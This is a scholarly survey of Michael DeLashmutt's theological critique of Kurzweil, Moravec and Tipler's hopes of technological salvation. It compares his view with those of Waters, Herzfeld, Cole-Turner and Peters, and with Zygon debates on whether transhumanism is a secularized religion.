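# Michael DeLashmutt's place in theological responses to transhumanism and the singularity

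## DeLashmutt's argument against technological salvation

Michael DeLashmutt is a theologian at the General Theological Seminary in New York who writes about technology and culture. His article *A Better Life Through Information Technology* appeared in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, in June 2006, when he was a teaching fellow at the University of Aberdeen. It discusses three writers on the future of computing: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler. DeLashmutt argues that all three expect information technology to provide what Christians look to God for.

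Transhumanism is a movement to overcome human limits such as ageing, weakness and death through technology. Its adherents hope for posthumans, beings without those limits who descend from humans or are made by them. One favourite proposal is mind uploading, which means transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. DeLashmutt mostly calls the hope for such a future "posthumanism".

Eschatology is teaching about last things: death, resurrection, and the end or fulfilment of the world. Christian theologians long left it to the final chapter of their textbooks. *The Importance of Eschatology to Christian Theology* recounts how Albert Schweitzer brought it back to the centre in 1906 by arguing that it was at the heart of how Jesus understood himself. In *Immanence for Transcendence*, a companion article for the journal *GOLEM*, DeLashmutt counts the belief in progress, socialist revolution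 and the hope of empire among secular eschatologies, and thinks posthumanism has survived the collapse of the others.

The argument relies most on the Protestant theologian Paul Tillich's definition of religion as ultimate concern. DeLashmutt's Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Sketches Towards a Theology of Technology* (2006), quotes Tillich's description of this concern as "the state of being grasped by something unconditional, holy, absolute". Such a concern involves the whole person, reason as well as feeling. It demands total surrender and promises ultimate fulfilment. By this definition, people can be religious without a church or a god, because whatever matters unconditionally to them has the place that God has for a believer. DeLashmutt also takes from Tillich the test that an authentic theology points beyond itself to something transcendent, or beyond the finite world, while an inauthentic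 one stops at something immanent, or within that world.

### From tools to salvation

DeLashmutt begins by defining technologies as tools that extend human agency and will but differ in kind from human beings. He argues that a tool's meaning depends on why people invented it and how they use it, so technology has no essence. He therefore disagrees with the philosophers Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Albert Borgmann, who in his reading think that technology has an essence that controls the surrounding culture. In his view, tools are neither good nor evil. The people who make and use them, and the systems those people work in, can be good or evil, and responsibility lies with them.

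This leaves him to explain how anyone could come to revere a mere tool. He distinguishes a technology's effect, which is what it does to an object, from its affect, which is the impression it makes on a person. Borrowing an example from Tillich, he argues that awe before a great ship or an aeroplane is proper as long as it is directed at the people and the machine together, and not at the machine alone. He thinks that with computers this mistake has developed into what the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called cybernetic totalism. DeLashmutt uses the phrase for the belief that things become more real, or better understood, once a computer represents them.

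DeLashmutt finds this belief in what he calls speculative science, which is scientific reflection mainly about what science may discover in the future. It differs from science fiction, in which a novelist invents a future in order to look back critically at the present. The speculative scientist extends present trends and values the present mainly as a route to what comes next. Speculative science also differs from thought experiments, which clarify a theory that someone may later prove or disprove. DeLashmutt's example is Schrödinger's cat, which quantum theory seems to leave both alive and dead. No one, he says, would argue that such a cat actually existed, whereas a speculative scientist might expect future physics to produce one. The example is poorly chosen because Tipler takes seriously the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which both outcomes do occur, in different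 branches of reality.

Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) and later writings that people have Stone Age brains that have not kept up with the world they live in. He calls present-day humans "uncomfortable half-breeds" of biology and technology, and expects the biological part to fall away. If the pattern and the process survive, he writes, "I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." In his view, the mind is to the brain as software is to a computer, so it can move to another machine.

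Tipler holds the same view of persons and applies it to the whole universe. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he defines life as information processing and a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test by convincing a human judge in conversation that it is human. He expects space probes to carry such programs away from the Earth before the Sun dies, and intelligence to gradually take over all matter. He assumes that the universe will then collapse to a single point, a singularity in the physicist's sense, and he calls this final boundary the Omega Point. He argues that the information available there grows without limit, which is enough to simulate the past exactly, including everyone who has died. This simulation is what he means by the resurrection of the dead.

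Kurzweil, known for inventions such as the first machine to read print aloud, predicts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that computers will move ever closer to the body, from keyboards to eye implants to brain implants, until transferring the mind from the brain to a machine seems a small step. For him, the singularity is the point at which humans and machines merge and progress accelerates without limit. DeLashmutt reads the whole forecast as resting on Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a later book, Kurzweil and Terry Grossman offer advice on diet and habits to help readers live until the technology arrives.

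### Why reductionism is not the main charge

All three men treat a person as a pattern that can move from one medium to another. DeLashmutt at first thought this reductionism was their chief fault, because it treats a person's spiritual, bodily and social life as only information. He reports that he changed his mind during the research and came to think it was a more serious theological problem that technology had become a carrier of ultimate concern.

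The change was wise, and the evidence for that is stronger than DeLashmutt suggests. He admits that Christians have often relied on a division between body and soul to explain how a person survives death. In *Modern Cosmology* (1997), a lecture on Tipler, the Munich theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg goes much further. He points out that our bodies exchange their matter throughout life, so resurrection does not need the same matter either. Following Thomas Aquinas, he locates the identity of the risen person in the "programme of our bodily existence" that the soul contains. If a leading Christian theologian can hold this view, the belief that identity lies in a pattern does not separate the posthuman hope from the Christian one.

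DeLashmutt's main criticism, at the end of the *Zygon* article, is that Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil make three errors. They are certain that future information technology will be able to do what they hope, they accept the myth of technological progress uncritically, and they believe that technology can "facilitate ultimate concern". He calls this kind of outlook a techno-theology.

DeLashmutt words the last error inconsistently. In the *GOLEM* version he says that posthumanists take technology for "an appropriate focus" of ultimate concern, which is a different accusation, since people can depend entirely on a technology without making it their ultimate concern. Kurzweil, in a passage that DeLashmutt quotes, says that the purpose of life is to evolve, and elsewhere in the *GOLEM* article DeLashmutt describes the posthumanists' ultimate concern as the avoidance of death. Evolution and survival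 both fit the quotations better than technology does. The charge still holds if either is the ultimate concern, because both are finite and fail Tillich's test. But every purely worldly hope fails that test by definition. For readers who doubt that anything unconditioned exists, the argument shows only that Kurzweil is a poor theologian, which he might concede.

It is also unclear how far the charge extends beyond the three men whose writings DeLashmutt uses as evidence. He mentions organised transhumanists only in passing, as fringe groups.

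DeLashmutt instead wants a theology of technology, a way of interpreting technology from within Christian belief and practice and of judging whether a given use is appropriate. In the thesis, he finds the beginnings of this approach in two of Kurzweil's secular critics. Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for limits on the most dangerous research. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted inventors to start from concrete human needs.

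### The quarrel over Tipler

Tipler is a difficult case because he says he is doing theology, which he calls a branch of physics. In *Breaking a Taboo*, Pannenberg credited him with breaking an intellectual taboo by writing about God and immortality as a physicist. Sjoerd Bonting, a biochemist and Anglican priest who wrote *Chaos Theology*, objected that Tipler had muddled two disciplines, since theology deals with the transcendent and science by definition deals only with this world. Pannenberg replied that if scientists cannot speak of God, then theology, as the language of God, can say little about the world, which Christians who hope for the renewal of the whole cosmos cannot accept.

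DeLashmutt sides with Pannenberg here. He more or less has to, because under Bonting's rule a theologian would have no standing to judge robotics and cosmology. But he rejects Pannenberg's approval of Tipler. He argues that Tipler's physics depends on a bad philosophy of technology, which assumes that technology has a fixed nature and that to model a thing on a computer is to understand it. In the thesis, he also objects that Tipler infers eternal life by calculation, whereas Christian hope rests on what God has done in Christ.

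DeLashmutt describes Pannenberg's approval as guarded and quotes a passage that he takes to be from personal correspondence. The passage actually comes from a lecture Pannenberg gave at a conference in Innsbruck in June 1997, and the lecture as a whole is more approving than the extract. Pannenberg thinks Tipler is justified in matching the Omega Point to what the Bible says of God, and he describes it as both immanent in every point of space and time and transcendent to each of them. DeLashmutt calls the same theory purely immanentist and does not address Pannenberg's reading, which leaves their disagreement unresolved on the point that matters most to him. The two are closer on Christ, since Pannenberg says that the risen Jesus already gives believers sufficient ground for hope and that they do not need the long detour through computers.

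### Death postponed and death conquered

The most valuable part of the *Zygon* article is its contrast between postponing death and defeating it. DeLashmutt argues that posthumanists can offer at best a very long life, at the end of which "death postponed still awaits its claim". In 1 Corinthians 15, Paul speaks of victory over death. Christ won this victory by dying and rising, and Christians share in it by following him through death to resurrection. Death is therefore both a defeated enemy and the way to a transformed life. DeLashmutt concludes that, for a Christian, avoiding death is tantamount to avoiding salvation.

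That last step goes further than Paul does. In the same chapter, he tells the Corinthians that "we shall not all sleep, but we shall all be changed." He holds that everyone must be changed, but he expects some believers to be alive at the end and to receive the new life without dying first.

The contrast works well enough against Kurzweil and Moravec, because an uploaded mind would last only as long as its hardware and power supply. It fits Tipler badly. The people he means to resurrect have already died, so he is hardly helping them avoid death, and he promises them endless experience. Tipler distinguishes the clock time of the universe, which runs out at the Omega Point, from the time a mind experiences, which depends on how fast it processes information. The second can be infinite even though the first is not. Suppose a mind keeps speeding up, so that its first thought takes half the remaining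 time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, infinitely many thoughts fit in before the end, and the mind never experiences a last one.

DeLashmutt knows about this and explains Tipler's two kinds of time in an endnote, but he doesn't revise the sentence about postponement. He gives a better reply in the *GOLEM* article, where he grants that Tipler may predict a resurrection into immortality but calls it "an immortality restricted to continued finitude". His objection is now to the kind of life Tipler offers, regardless of its length. Joy had made a similar point about Kurzweil without any theology, saying that people who scatter to the stars may well take their problems with them. In the thesis, DeLashmutt turns this into a biblical image of a new Eden whose inhabitants still suffer from the condition that got them expelled from the old one. This version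 of the argument no longer depends on the technology failing, and a reader need not be a Christian to find it persuasive.

### Is the hope selfish?

The *GOLEM* article adds three ethical problems to the three errors. Posthumanists treat avoiding physical death as an ultimate concern and equate it with really living. They set the individual above the common good. They also devalue present humanity for the sake of a future one.

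DeLashmutt calls the whole pursuit of technological salvation "self-centred", drawing on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who holds that suffering and death are what connect us to other people. The description fits a book that teaches its readers how to live long enough to live forever. It does not obviously fit Moravec, who looks forward to a world in which the human race has been "swept away" by its own creations. He regards those creations as children, and a parent who hopes that the children will do better is not usually called selfish. Nor does the description obviously fit Tipler, who wants to resurrect everybody.

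One could defend the charge by basing it on unequal access rather than advocates' motives. Joy worried that only the very wealthiest would get Kurzweil's radical life extension, and asked who would answer for those left behind. That worry is serious even if every advocate is generous, but a fair-minded transhumanist could share it and try to address it, and it does not show that the wish to live longer is itself a vice. Kurzweil has a point when he says that medicine already reflects a general dislike of death. DeLashmutt proposes judging technologies by whether they are appropriate, but does not say how to distinguish treatment from denial of death.

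The complaint about devaluing the present has better support in the texts, and Moravec's "half-breeds" is the obvious example. DeLashmutt concedes that the same complaint can be made against Christians, because Pannenberg and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin both ground human existence in its future state. He replies that for Pannenberg the kingdom of God is already present with full authority, so people now living share in it and are not just a means to it. But in the *Zygon* article he had said that Moravec's technological kingdom is also already emerging and awaits its completion. If both kingdoms are partly here, they differ in whether God or engineers bring them about, and the ethical complaint becomes the theological one again.

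### What has happened since 2006

Whether certainty about future technology is justified is partly a factual question, and developments since DeLashmutt's thesis have weakened his position on it. He wrote in the thesis that actual research on artificial intelligence was "a far cry" from Kurzweil's spiritual machines. By late 2026, AI systems were writing software and proving new mathematical theorems, and the length of the tasks they could finish on their own was growing quickly. Forecasters still disagree widely about how soon machines will match the best human experts in every field, but Kurzweil's confidence in machine intelligence looks far less like blind faith than it did in 2006.

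A machine's ability to do an expert's work does not support his confidence in uploading, because it is not evidence that a mind can be copied from the brain or that the copy would be the same person. Tipler's account of immortality also depends on cosmology, and Pannenberg observed in 1997 that most cosmologists did not expect the collapse of the universe that the theory requires.

In *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila* (2026), a July column for Religion News Service, DeLashmutt approaches AI from a different angle, reporting from a conference of Anglican colleges and universities. The column's summary line describes North Atlantic fears about AI as justified, and DeLashmutt lists weaker critical thinking, heavy use of energy and water, and badly paid labour. But he argues that resistance can also be a luxury for institutions that already have large libraries and endowments.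 Of the 30 leaders from 12 countries who answered a survey for the conference, nearly half were from India. Respondents from the Global South more often raised cost, infrastructure and access. Of the 30 institutions, 24 already used AI in teaching. DeLashmutt calls the survey small and its categories blunt.

DeLashmutt does not return to the 2006 critique in the column or mention transhumanism, immortality or ultimate concern, so the column is not evidence that he has softened towards Kurzweil. He still holds that a technology's meaning lies in its use and that its users must answer for it. He asks Christians to resist "both technophilia and technophobia", but this time he writes mostly about technophobia. The remark he found most memorable came from a colleague from Kenya, who said, in DeLashmutt's paraphrase, that what one person sees as a shortcut may be the only path another person has.

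## Arguments from Christian doctrine: Waters, Herzfeld and Cole-Turner compared with DeLashmutt

In June 2006 DeLashmutt complained that Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler had received "surprisingly little critical reflection within academic theology". Neither his *Zygon* article nor its *GOLEM* companion cites Brent Waters, Noreen Herzfeld or Ronald Cole-Turner, though all three have written a good deal about transhumanism.

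DeLashmutt's omission of Waters and Cole-Turner is easy to excuse. Waters, a Christian ethicist at Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary in Illinois, published *From Human to Posthuman*, which discusses Kurzweil and Moravec, only that same year. Cole-Turner, a Reformed theologian, had written on cloning in the 1990s, but his main work on transhumanism came later. The omission of Herzfeld is harder to excuse, though the theological literature may have been small. She is a computer scientist and theologian at St. John's University in Minnesota, and in 2002 she published both *In Our Image*, a book on artificial intelligence and the human spirit, and an essay that set cybernetic immortality against Christian resurrection, which is very nearly DeLashmutt's own subject. He knew of her, because his thesis, dated two months before the *Zygon* article, has a short subsection on her in its chapter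 on computing.

### Christ and the limits of creatures

Waters begins with history. According to Jennifer Baldwin's *Zygon* review of *From Human to Posthuman*, he thinks Western culture first replaced belief in providence, God's guidance of events, with belief in progress, and then lost confidence in progress too. That left only process, or change without a destination, and technology became an end rather than a means. If the world is fundamentally information, and information has no meaning of its own, people may rewrite whatever they like, including themselves. Posthumanists therefore want to create beings superior to humans, whereas modern reformers wanted to improve humans.

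DeLashmutt, by contrast, accuses his three authors of believing in progress too much. His reading is closer to the texts, at least on Kurzweil, who expects progress to accelerate without limit and so has not lost faith in it.

Waters also doubts that secular critics such as Leon Kass, who warns of dehumanisation, and Francis Fukuyama, who appeals to human dignity, can dissuade a convinced transhumanist. This is uncomfortable for DeLashmutt, who borrows from Fukuyama when he calls the hope for endless life self-centred. Waters is equally critical of fellow theologians. Philip Hefner calls human beings "created co-creators", meaning that God made them and gave them the freedom to share in creating. Waters thinks that Hefner, Teilhard de Chardin and the theologian Arthur Peacocke share the posthumanists' open-ended drive for mastery, and he calls their theology "posthuman discourse with a pronounced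 Christian dialect".

He finds Christ missing from them. Waters holds that Christ reveals where the world came from, how its history unfolds and where it is going. People therefore receive their destiny and are not free to design another. They have limited dominion over the earth and exercise their freedom by obeying God. Waters accepts new technology as long as it does not destroy the image of God in people.

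Waters develops the point about limits in a 2011 essay, *Whose Salvation? Which Eschatology?*, which treats transhumanism and Christianity as rival religions of salvation. Burdett and Lorrimar, in *Creatures Bound For Glory*, report that for Waters our limitations mark us as creatures and are the basis on which we flourish. He particularly wants to keep birth and mortality. His 2017 article on wilful control returns to both and, according to Herzfeld's introduction to *Religion and the New Technologies* (2017), examines our desire to control them.

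But Christians also hope to stop being mortal. DeLashmutt opens his *GOLEM* article with the promise in Revelation that "Death will be no more." If mortality were essential to being a creature, the risen dead would no longer be creatures. Waters can reply that mortality belongs to creatures for now and that only God may lift it. But then he is objecting to who lifts the limit, and his argument depends much less on the limit itself being good than it seemed to.

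Baldwin also worries that an appeal to Christ will be ignored if the culture has drifted as far from Christianity as Waters claims. She is probably right, but a doctrine can be true without persuading transhumanists like Kurzweil. A more serious problem is that Waters's rule for acceptable technology depends on what the image of God is, and theologians have never agreed about that.

### The image of God and the body

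Genesis 1 states that God created human beings in his image but does not explain what this means. In *Theology and Technology*, Herzfeld sorts the interpretations into three groups. On the substantive reading, the image is a property that each person has, usually reason. On the functional reading, it is the task of ruling the earth as God's deputies. On the relational reading, people bear the image in their relationships.

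The relational reading owes most to the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, who based it on two details of the text. The first is that God says "let us make" human beings. Barth takes the plural to mean that God is speaking to himself, so there is already relationship within God, which Christians express in the doctrine of the Trinity. The second is that God creates humanity as "male and female", also a plural. Barth concludes that to be in God's image is to live in relationship with God and with other people.

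If the image of God is reason, a machine that reasons well has as strong a claim to it as anyone, and a mind moved to a computer, as Moravec imagined, would lose nothing that mattered. If the image lies in relationships, a mind's pattern alone is not what God made. In *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023), Herzfeld applies Barth's conditions for a real encounter to machines. Two people must look each other in the eye, speak and listen, help one another, and do all this gladly.

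The step from relationships to bodies is the weak one. Barth's first example of relationship is God's own inner life, which needs no body, and it is not obvious why an uploaded woman could not talk with her children. The argument needs the extra premise that human relationships depend on bodies. Burdett and Lorrimar find this premise in the work of the Oxford theologian Celia Deane-Drummond, for whom the body is where we connect with other creatures. In their *Zygon* article on salvation, *In Tech We Trust?*, Menacho and Puig-Puig (2025) look to neurology for support, citing António Damasio's work for the claim that human reason cannot survive without a continuous connection between brain and body. That is a reason to doubt that a brain pattern alone would think like a person, but it does not rule out a simulated body that sends the right signals.

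The body matters to DeLashmutt, but he doesn't base his case on it. He objects that in Moravec's account, as he reads it, body, world and community make no difference to what a mind experiences. He also describes the Christian hope as the transfiguration of the flesh, and in a note to the *GOLEM* article he points to the wound in the risen Christ's side, which connects the new body to the old. But he judged reductionism the lesser problem, while Herzfeld treats it as close to central.

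DeLashmutt and Herzfeld also disagree about tools. Both hold that technology has no will of its own, but Herzfeld counts roads, skills and social customs as technology, and she thinks these shape people who never chose them. Her example is Thoreau at Walden, who could refuse to ride the railway but could not undo what the tracks had done to the countryside. Herzfeld's argument is stronger. If most people in a society took up enhancement, those who refused would still have to compete with the enhanced, and DeLashmutt's advice to reflect on one's own use of technology would not help them much. Herzfeld cites the philosopher Michael Sandel's fear of such an "arms race".

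Herzfeld takes her own rule from the early chapters of Genesis. She argues that technology is necessary, but that people who use it without a right relationship to God, one another and the rest of creation can expect disaster. The tower of Babel is one warning, and Noah's ark is the hopeful case. In discussing Cain and Abel, she mistakenly gives the new technology of agriculture to Abel, whom God favoured, although the farmer in Genesis is Cain. Correcting the mistake strengthens her argument, because the murderer is then the man with the new technology.

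Herzfeld is most comfortable with technology when it is used for medicine, because Jesus healed the sick and told his disciples to do the same. On the larger ambition to master death, she quotes the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr's warning against the desire to keep "man's end under his control and power". She contrasts that desire with his account of a faith that does not pretend to certainty.

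### Grace and who brings the change about

Cole-Turner is the least hostile to transhumanism of the four. He edited *Transhumanism and Transcendence* (2011), a collection with contributions from Waters and the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters. His 2012 *Zygon* paper, *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compares Kurzweil's singularity with the popular evangelical belief that Christ will take living Christians to heaven. This belief is another difficulty for DeLashmutt's claim that avoiding death means avoiding salvation, because those Christians would be saved without dying.

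In a 2015 essay on "Christians and other transhumanists", Cole-Turner claimed that "Christianity gave birth to transhumanism." Menacho and Puig-Puig, who quote the line, call it somewhat provocative. He means that the movement's key word began as a name for the Christian idea of deification, or theosis, the teaching that human beings come to share in God's life by grace. The origin of a word is weak evidence for the origin of a movement, but the essay does establish that Christians cannot object in principle to going beyond the human, since they have long hoped to do so.

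Cole-Turner makes the fuller argument in a 2022 essay, which Peters (2024) summarises in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*. He argues that Christian hope is never limited to what creation can produce on its own, whether by evolution or by human engineering, but that God's transforming presence always reaches creation through created things. He therefore thinks that theologians who contrast God's gift too sharply with the new things that emerge from creation, including technology, have misunderstood how grace works.

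Herzfeld reports that Hefner regards a new vaccine as a case of God healing people through human creativity. A patient who thanks God for her recovery does not usually think the doctors did less because of it. In the same way, engineers might do something that God is also doing through them.

This challenges the contrast DeLashmutt most needs to defend, between a Christian hope that lies in God's hands and a posthuman hope that lies in human technology. He treats the two as alternatives, but Burdett and Lorrimar hold that divine and human action complement each other rather than compete. If they are right, it is not enough for DeLashmutt to show that a hoped-for change would come through machines. He must also show that God would not use machines to bring about that particular change.

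He can do this for resurrection, at least on Christian premises. Burdett and Lorrimar themselves borrow the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann's distinction between *futurum*, the future that grows out of the present, and *adventus*, the future that comes to the present from God. Technology may improve the first, but only grace brings the second. DeLashmutt draws almost the same line between speculative science and Christian hope. Menacho and Puig-Puig add that no machine could deify anyone, because they understand deification as a share in the love within the Trinity, and nobody can compel love. They leave open whether technology might sometimes help grace.

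Cole-Turner's test for that is whether a technology contributes "to the purposes of God". This is a good question but a poor rule, since almost anybody can claim to be serving God's purposes. He is more concrete about germline therapy, which changes genes that descendants will inherit. Herzfeld reports his observation that most churches do not oppose it if its purpose is purely therapeutic and doctors do not use in vitro fertilisation or manipulate the embryo outside the body. These strict conditions would exclude the embryo editing for resistance to HIV that a Chinese laboratory carried out in 2018. But Cole-Turner is describing what churches accept, which does not settle what his own theology would permit.

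| | DeLashmutt | Waters | Herzfeld | Cole-Turner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main doctrine | Last things, read with Tillich | Christ, providence and last things | The image of God | Grace and deification |
| What is wrong with the hope | It treats something finite as ultimate | It refuses the limits of creatures | It reduces a person to a pattern | Nothing in principle, unless it leaves out grace |
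| Is the body essential? | Yes, but this is not his main charge | Yes, with birth and mortality | Yes | Not central to his case |
| Who brings about the change? | God, by breaking in | God, in Christ | God, whom people trust without controlling the outcome | God, through created things |
| Acceptable technology | What is appropriate in the light of faith | What leaves the image of God intact | Healing, and tools within right relationships | What serves God's purposes |

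### Would Moravec be preserved?

Moravec claims that if the mind's pattern survives, "I am preserved". This claim is useful for comparing the four theologians because they would object to different parts of it.

Herzfeld writes that uploading assumes the essential part of the self is merely a pattern, which she would reject. Peters reports that she considers disembodied human existence neither feasible nor desirable. Moravec unexpectedly agrees with her that such an existence would hardly be human. In a 1997 essay that Peters quotes, he admits that a mind free of every trace of its old body "would be hardly human: it will have become an AI". He finds this prospect wonderful, but he can hardly promise people that they will be there to enjoy it if being human is an important part of who they are.

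Waters could accept that a copy would preserve Moravec and still object to the wish to be preserved this way. Someone who can be restored from a file no longer has a life with a given end, and Waters thinks such limits help make a creature's life good. DeLashmutt could also accept that the copy preserves Moravec, but he would argue that the preserved Moravec is as finite as before and still depends on something that cannot support an ultimate hope.

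Cole-Turner has no principle that rules out Moravec's procedure. Judging from his essays, he would ask what the preservation was for, since a faithful copy by definition leaves a person unchanged, whereas deification changes people. Peters objects more bluntly that Moravec's machine would preserve the sinner along with everything else, resulting in "an unredeemed immortality". He adds that this immortality would last only as long as someone kept paying for the electricity.

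A non-Christian can accept almost all of Herzfeld's objection, because it depends on how minds relate to bodies, which scientists can partly investigate. Kass makes a secular argument similar to Waters's. According to Burdett and Lorrimar, he argues that finitude is a condition of seriousness, virtue and a taste for beauty. Waters himself would not expect this to convince many people without Christ. Peters's objection can also be made without the word "sin", as the claim that cleverer people are not automatically better people, and Menacho and Puig-Puig point out that Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, holds that almost any level of intelligence could serve almost any goal. Cole-Turner's question about God's purposes and DeLashmutt's demand for something unconditioned cannot be put in secular terms, but DeLashmutt's point about carrying old troubles into a longer life can.

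### DeLashmutt's Christian posthumanism

Peters is friendlier to enhancement than this talk of sin suggests. In a 2017 article on gene editing, he compares the ethical situation to a yellow traffic light and recommends driving on while watching for potholes. He argues that creativity belongs to the image of God, as Hefner taught. Citing Herzfeld, he adds that relationship belongs to it too, so people should judge what they create by how it affects others.

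Peters is nevertheless wary of the phrase "Christian transhumanism", because it makes transhumanism the noun and Christianity only the modifier. He prefers "transhumanist Christianity", in which the Christian mission decides what to adopt and what to discard. He would require gratitude to God for human creativity, a view of technology as only a means, and realism about sin. In a column for Patheos, *Religious Transhumanism 9*, he asks whether greater intelligence could contribute to virtuous living, love of neighbour or holiness. If it could, he thinks, Christianity might take on a transhumanist accent. But he believes that knowledge does not cure sin, so it is unclear how much transhumanism would influence Christianity on his account.

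DeLashmutt could accept nearly all of this. He too thinks of technologies as tools, wants a theology of technology and insists on human fallenness. In the abstract of his *Zygon* article, he even promises to ground human creativity in God's creative activity, which is close to Hefner's idea, but he does little with it in the article.

In the *GOLEM* article DeLashmutt goes further and describes a Christian posthumanism. He writes that the incarnation and the resurrection of the body are about human flesh becoming "a divinely fashioned posthumanity". Waters might well hear the Christian dialect again, and Cole-Turner would recognise his own theme of deification. But DeLashmutt adds that Christians expect this change only through "a radical breaking through of divine activity", and here he seems to disagree with Cole-Turner, who would ask which created thing God breaks through in. DeLashmutt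 could answer that it is the human body, because he says that people already experience the new reality and that the bodily resurrection of Jesus is the evidence. On this answer technology has no part in resurrection, but God could still use it for smaller changes. DeLashmutt does not draw that conclusion. If he did, his position would be very close to that of Peters, but he would still not share Cole-Turner's hope that technology might have a part in the larger transformation.

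Neither Peters in 2024 nor Menacho and Puig-Puig in 2025 cites DeLashmutt, though both come close to his argument. Menacho and Puig-Puig contrast an immanent salvation with a transcendent one, individual benefit with communion, and trust in technology with trust in God. Like DeLashmutt, they distinguish escaping death from defeating it. They add the argument that Christian salvation reaches people who died before their time or lived under oppression, whereas transhumanists offer these people nothing. This is a powerful objection to Kurzweil. It does not strictly apply to Tipler, who means to bring everyone back, but he would return victims and their killers to life on the same terms.

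## The debate in Zygon over whether transhumanism is a secularized religion

*Zygon*, which published DeLashmutt's first article in June 2006, often prints groups of articles on one theme, sometimes with a reply from the author under discussion. Two such groups, in December 2006 and December 2012, bear on whether transhumanism is a secularized religion, meaning a worldview that keeps a religion's themes or structure without its God.

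People who call transhumanism a secularized religion may mean that its hopes resemble religious ones, descend historically from them, or serve the functions of a religion for those who hold them. Each claim needs its own evidence. To show resemblance, a scholar has to compare texts, and the comparison shows little if ordinary secular movements share the same features. Showing descent requires evidence that particular people took ideas from a religious source, or at least that the ideas developed where the religion was strong and not elsewhere. Showing function requires evidence about adherents, such as whether the hopes console them, guide their decisions and hold them together as a group. A book by Kurzweil can show what he hopes for, but not whether those hopes guide his readers' lives.

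### Szerszynski and DeLashmutt on the sacred

The December 2006 group discusses *Nature, Technology and the Sacred* (2005) by Bronislaw Szerszynski, a sociologist at Lancaster University. On the usual account of secularization, which goes back to Max Weber, religion retreated as science and technology advanced, and nature became mere material for human use. Szerszynski thinks the sacred changed form rather than disappearing. The Estonian theologian Anne Kull (2006), in *Mutations of Nature, Technology, and the Western Sacred*, sets out the stages of this change. People in the Middle Ages saw nature as a web of symbols. Later theologians, who stressed God's will, saw it as the product of God's direct activity. Natural scientists took over this picture and eventually removed God from it. Szerszynski calls the whole history the "long arc" of institutional monotheism and finds its latest stage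 in such things as environmentalism and alternative medicine.

This is a claim about the descent of modern science as a whole. It is also very hard to refute, because on Szerszynski's terms no amount of unbelief could count against it. He suggests that the sacred seems to disappear whenever one form of it gives way to another, and he treats even the idea that there is no God as part of a particular ordering of the sacred.

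In *The Technological Imaginary* (2006), DeLashmutt welcomes the challenge to Weber but complains that Szerszynski neglects imagination and myth. He recommends Friedrich Dessauer (1881–1963) on imagination. Dessauer, an early radiologist, believed that inventors uncover forms that already exist in the mind of God. His inventor looks at the finished machine and thinks "I have found you", not "I have made you". Dessauer's view gives some content to the June article's promise to ground human creativity in God's. But it fits badly with that article's claim that technology has no essence, because Dessauer thought he had found the essence of technology in invention.

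DeLashmutt argues that the stories people tell about technology, and the salvation they hope for from it, are among the chief signs that it keeps a sacred power "in spite of our protestations of secularity". He adds that technologists could not express such hopes without the images of science fiction. That is an interesting suggestion about how the hopes spread, and a historian could test it, but he names no engineer who picked them up this way. He also blurs the June article's distinction between science fiction and speculative science by now saying that the myths of both "illustrate sacred truths". If Moravec's myths do that, it is less clear what was wrong with them.

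Szerszynski responded in the same issue with *A Reply to Anne Kull, Eduardo Cruz, and Michael DeLashmutt* (2006). He agrees that he could have said more about science fiction, but he thinks Dessauer wrongly applied one modern Western understanding of craft to all invention. He has a similar worry about imagination. He argues that medieval readers found meaning in the world itself, and that people began to treat imagination as the source of everything else only after they had reduced reality to what they could observe. If so, DeLashmutt's case that secularization never quite happened relies on a concept that secularization produced. DeLashmutt could fairly reply that a concept with a late origin may still describe something real.

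The most useful part of Szerszynski's reply for the wider debate is a brief passage on two German philosophers. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of history as linear progress has Jewish and Christian roots. Hans Blumenberg answered that the modern age was a real break with the past, but that people kept asking the old questions and wrongly expected to answer them with modern ideas, which he called "reoccupation". Szerszynski places himself closer to Löwith, but Blumenberg's account would explain Kurzweil rather well. Christians taught Europeans to ask how history ends and what becomes of the dead, and a futurist who feels obliged to answer will produce something that looks like eschatology, even if the answer comes entirely from computing.

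### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic writing

Apocalyptic writers in ancient Judaism and Christianity expected God to overthrow the present evil order soon and replace it with a perfect one. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion then at Manhattan College, named a modern counterpart in popular robotics books "Apocalyptic AI". In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three shared elements: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. His *Zygon* article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), extends the list. He draws on Paul's letters, Revelation and three Jewish works outside the Hebrew Bible (1 Enoch, 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra) for the ancient side, and mainly on two books each by Moravec and Kurzweil for the modern side.

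| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good against evil | Mind against body |
| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | Minds learn slowly, forget quickly and die with the body |
| New world | A kingdom of God, free of evil | Cyberspace, and in the end a universe that has become a thinking computer |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robot bodies, then virtual ones |
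| The dead | God raises them | Future minds simulate them so exactly that they live again |
| Inevitability | God has ordained the change, and it is near | Evolution guarantees the change, and it is near |

Geraci's case for resemblance is more careful than DeLashmutt's. He says which texts he is comparing, and he reports exceptions, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. The rows on new bodies and the dead are the strongest, since few secular movements make promises about either. The rows on dualism and alienation are weaker. The ancient writers protested against injustice, whereas Moravec complains about poor memory and short lives, and blames the body rather than wicked people. Much of the likeness between these attitudes comes from calling both of them alienation.

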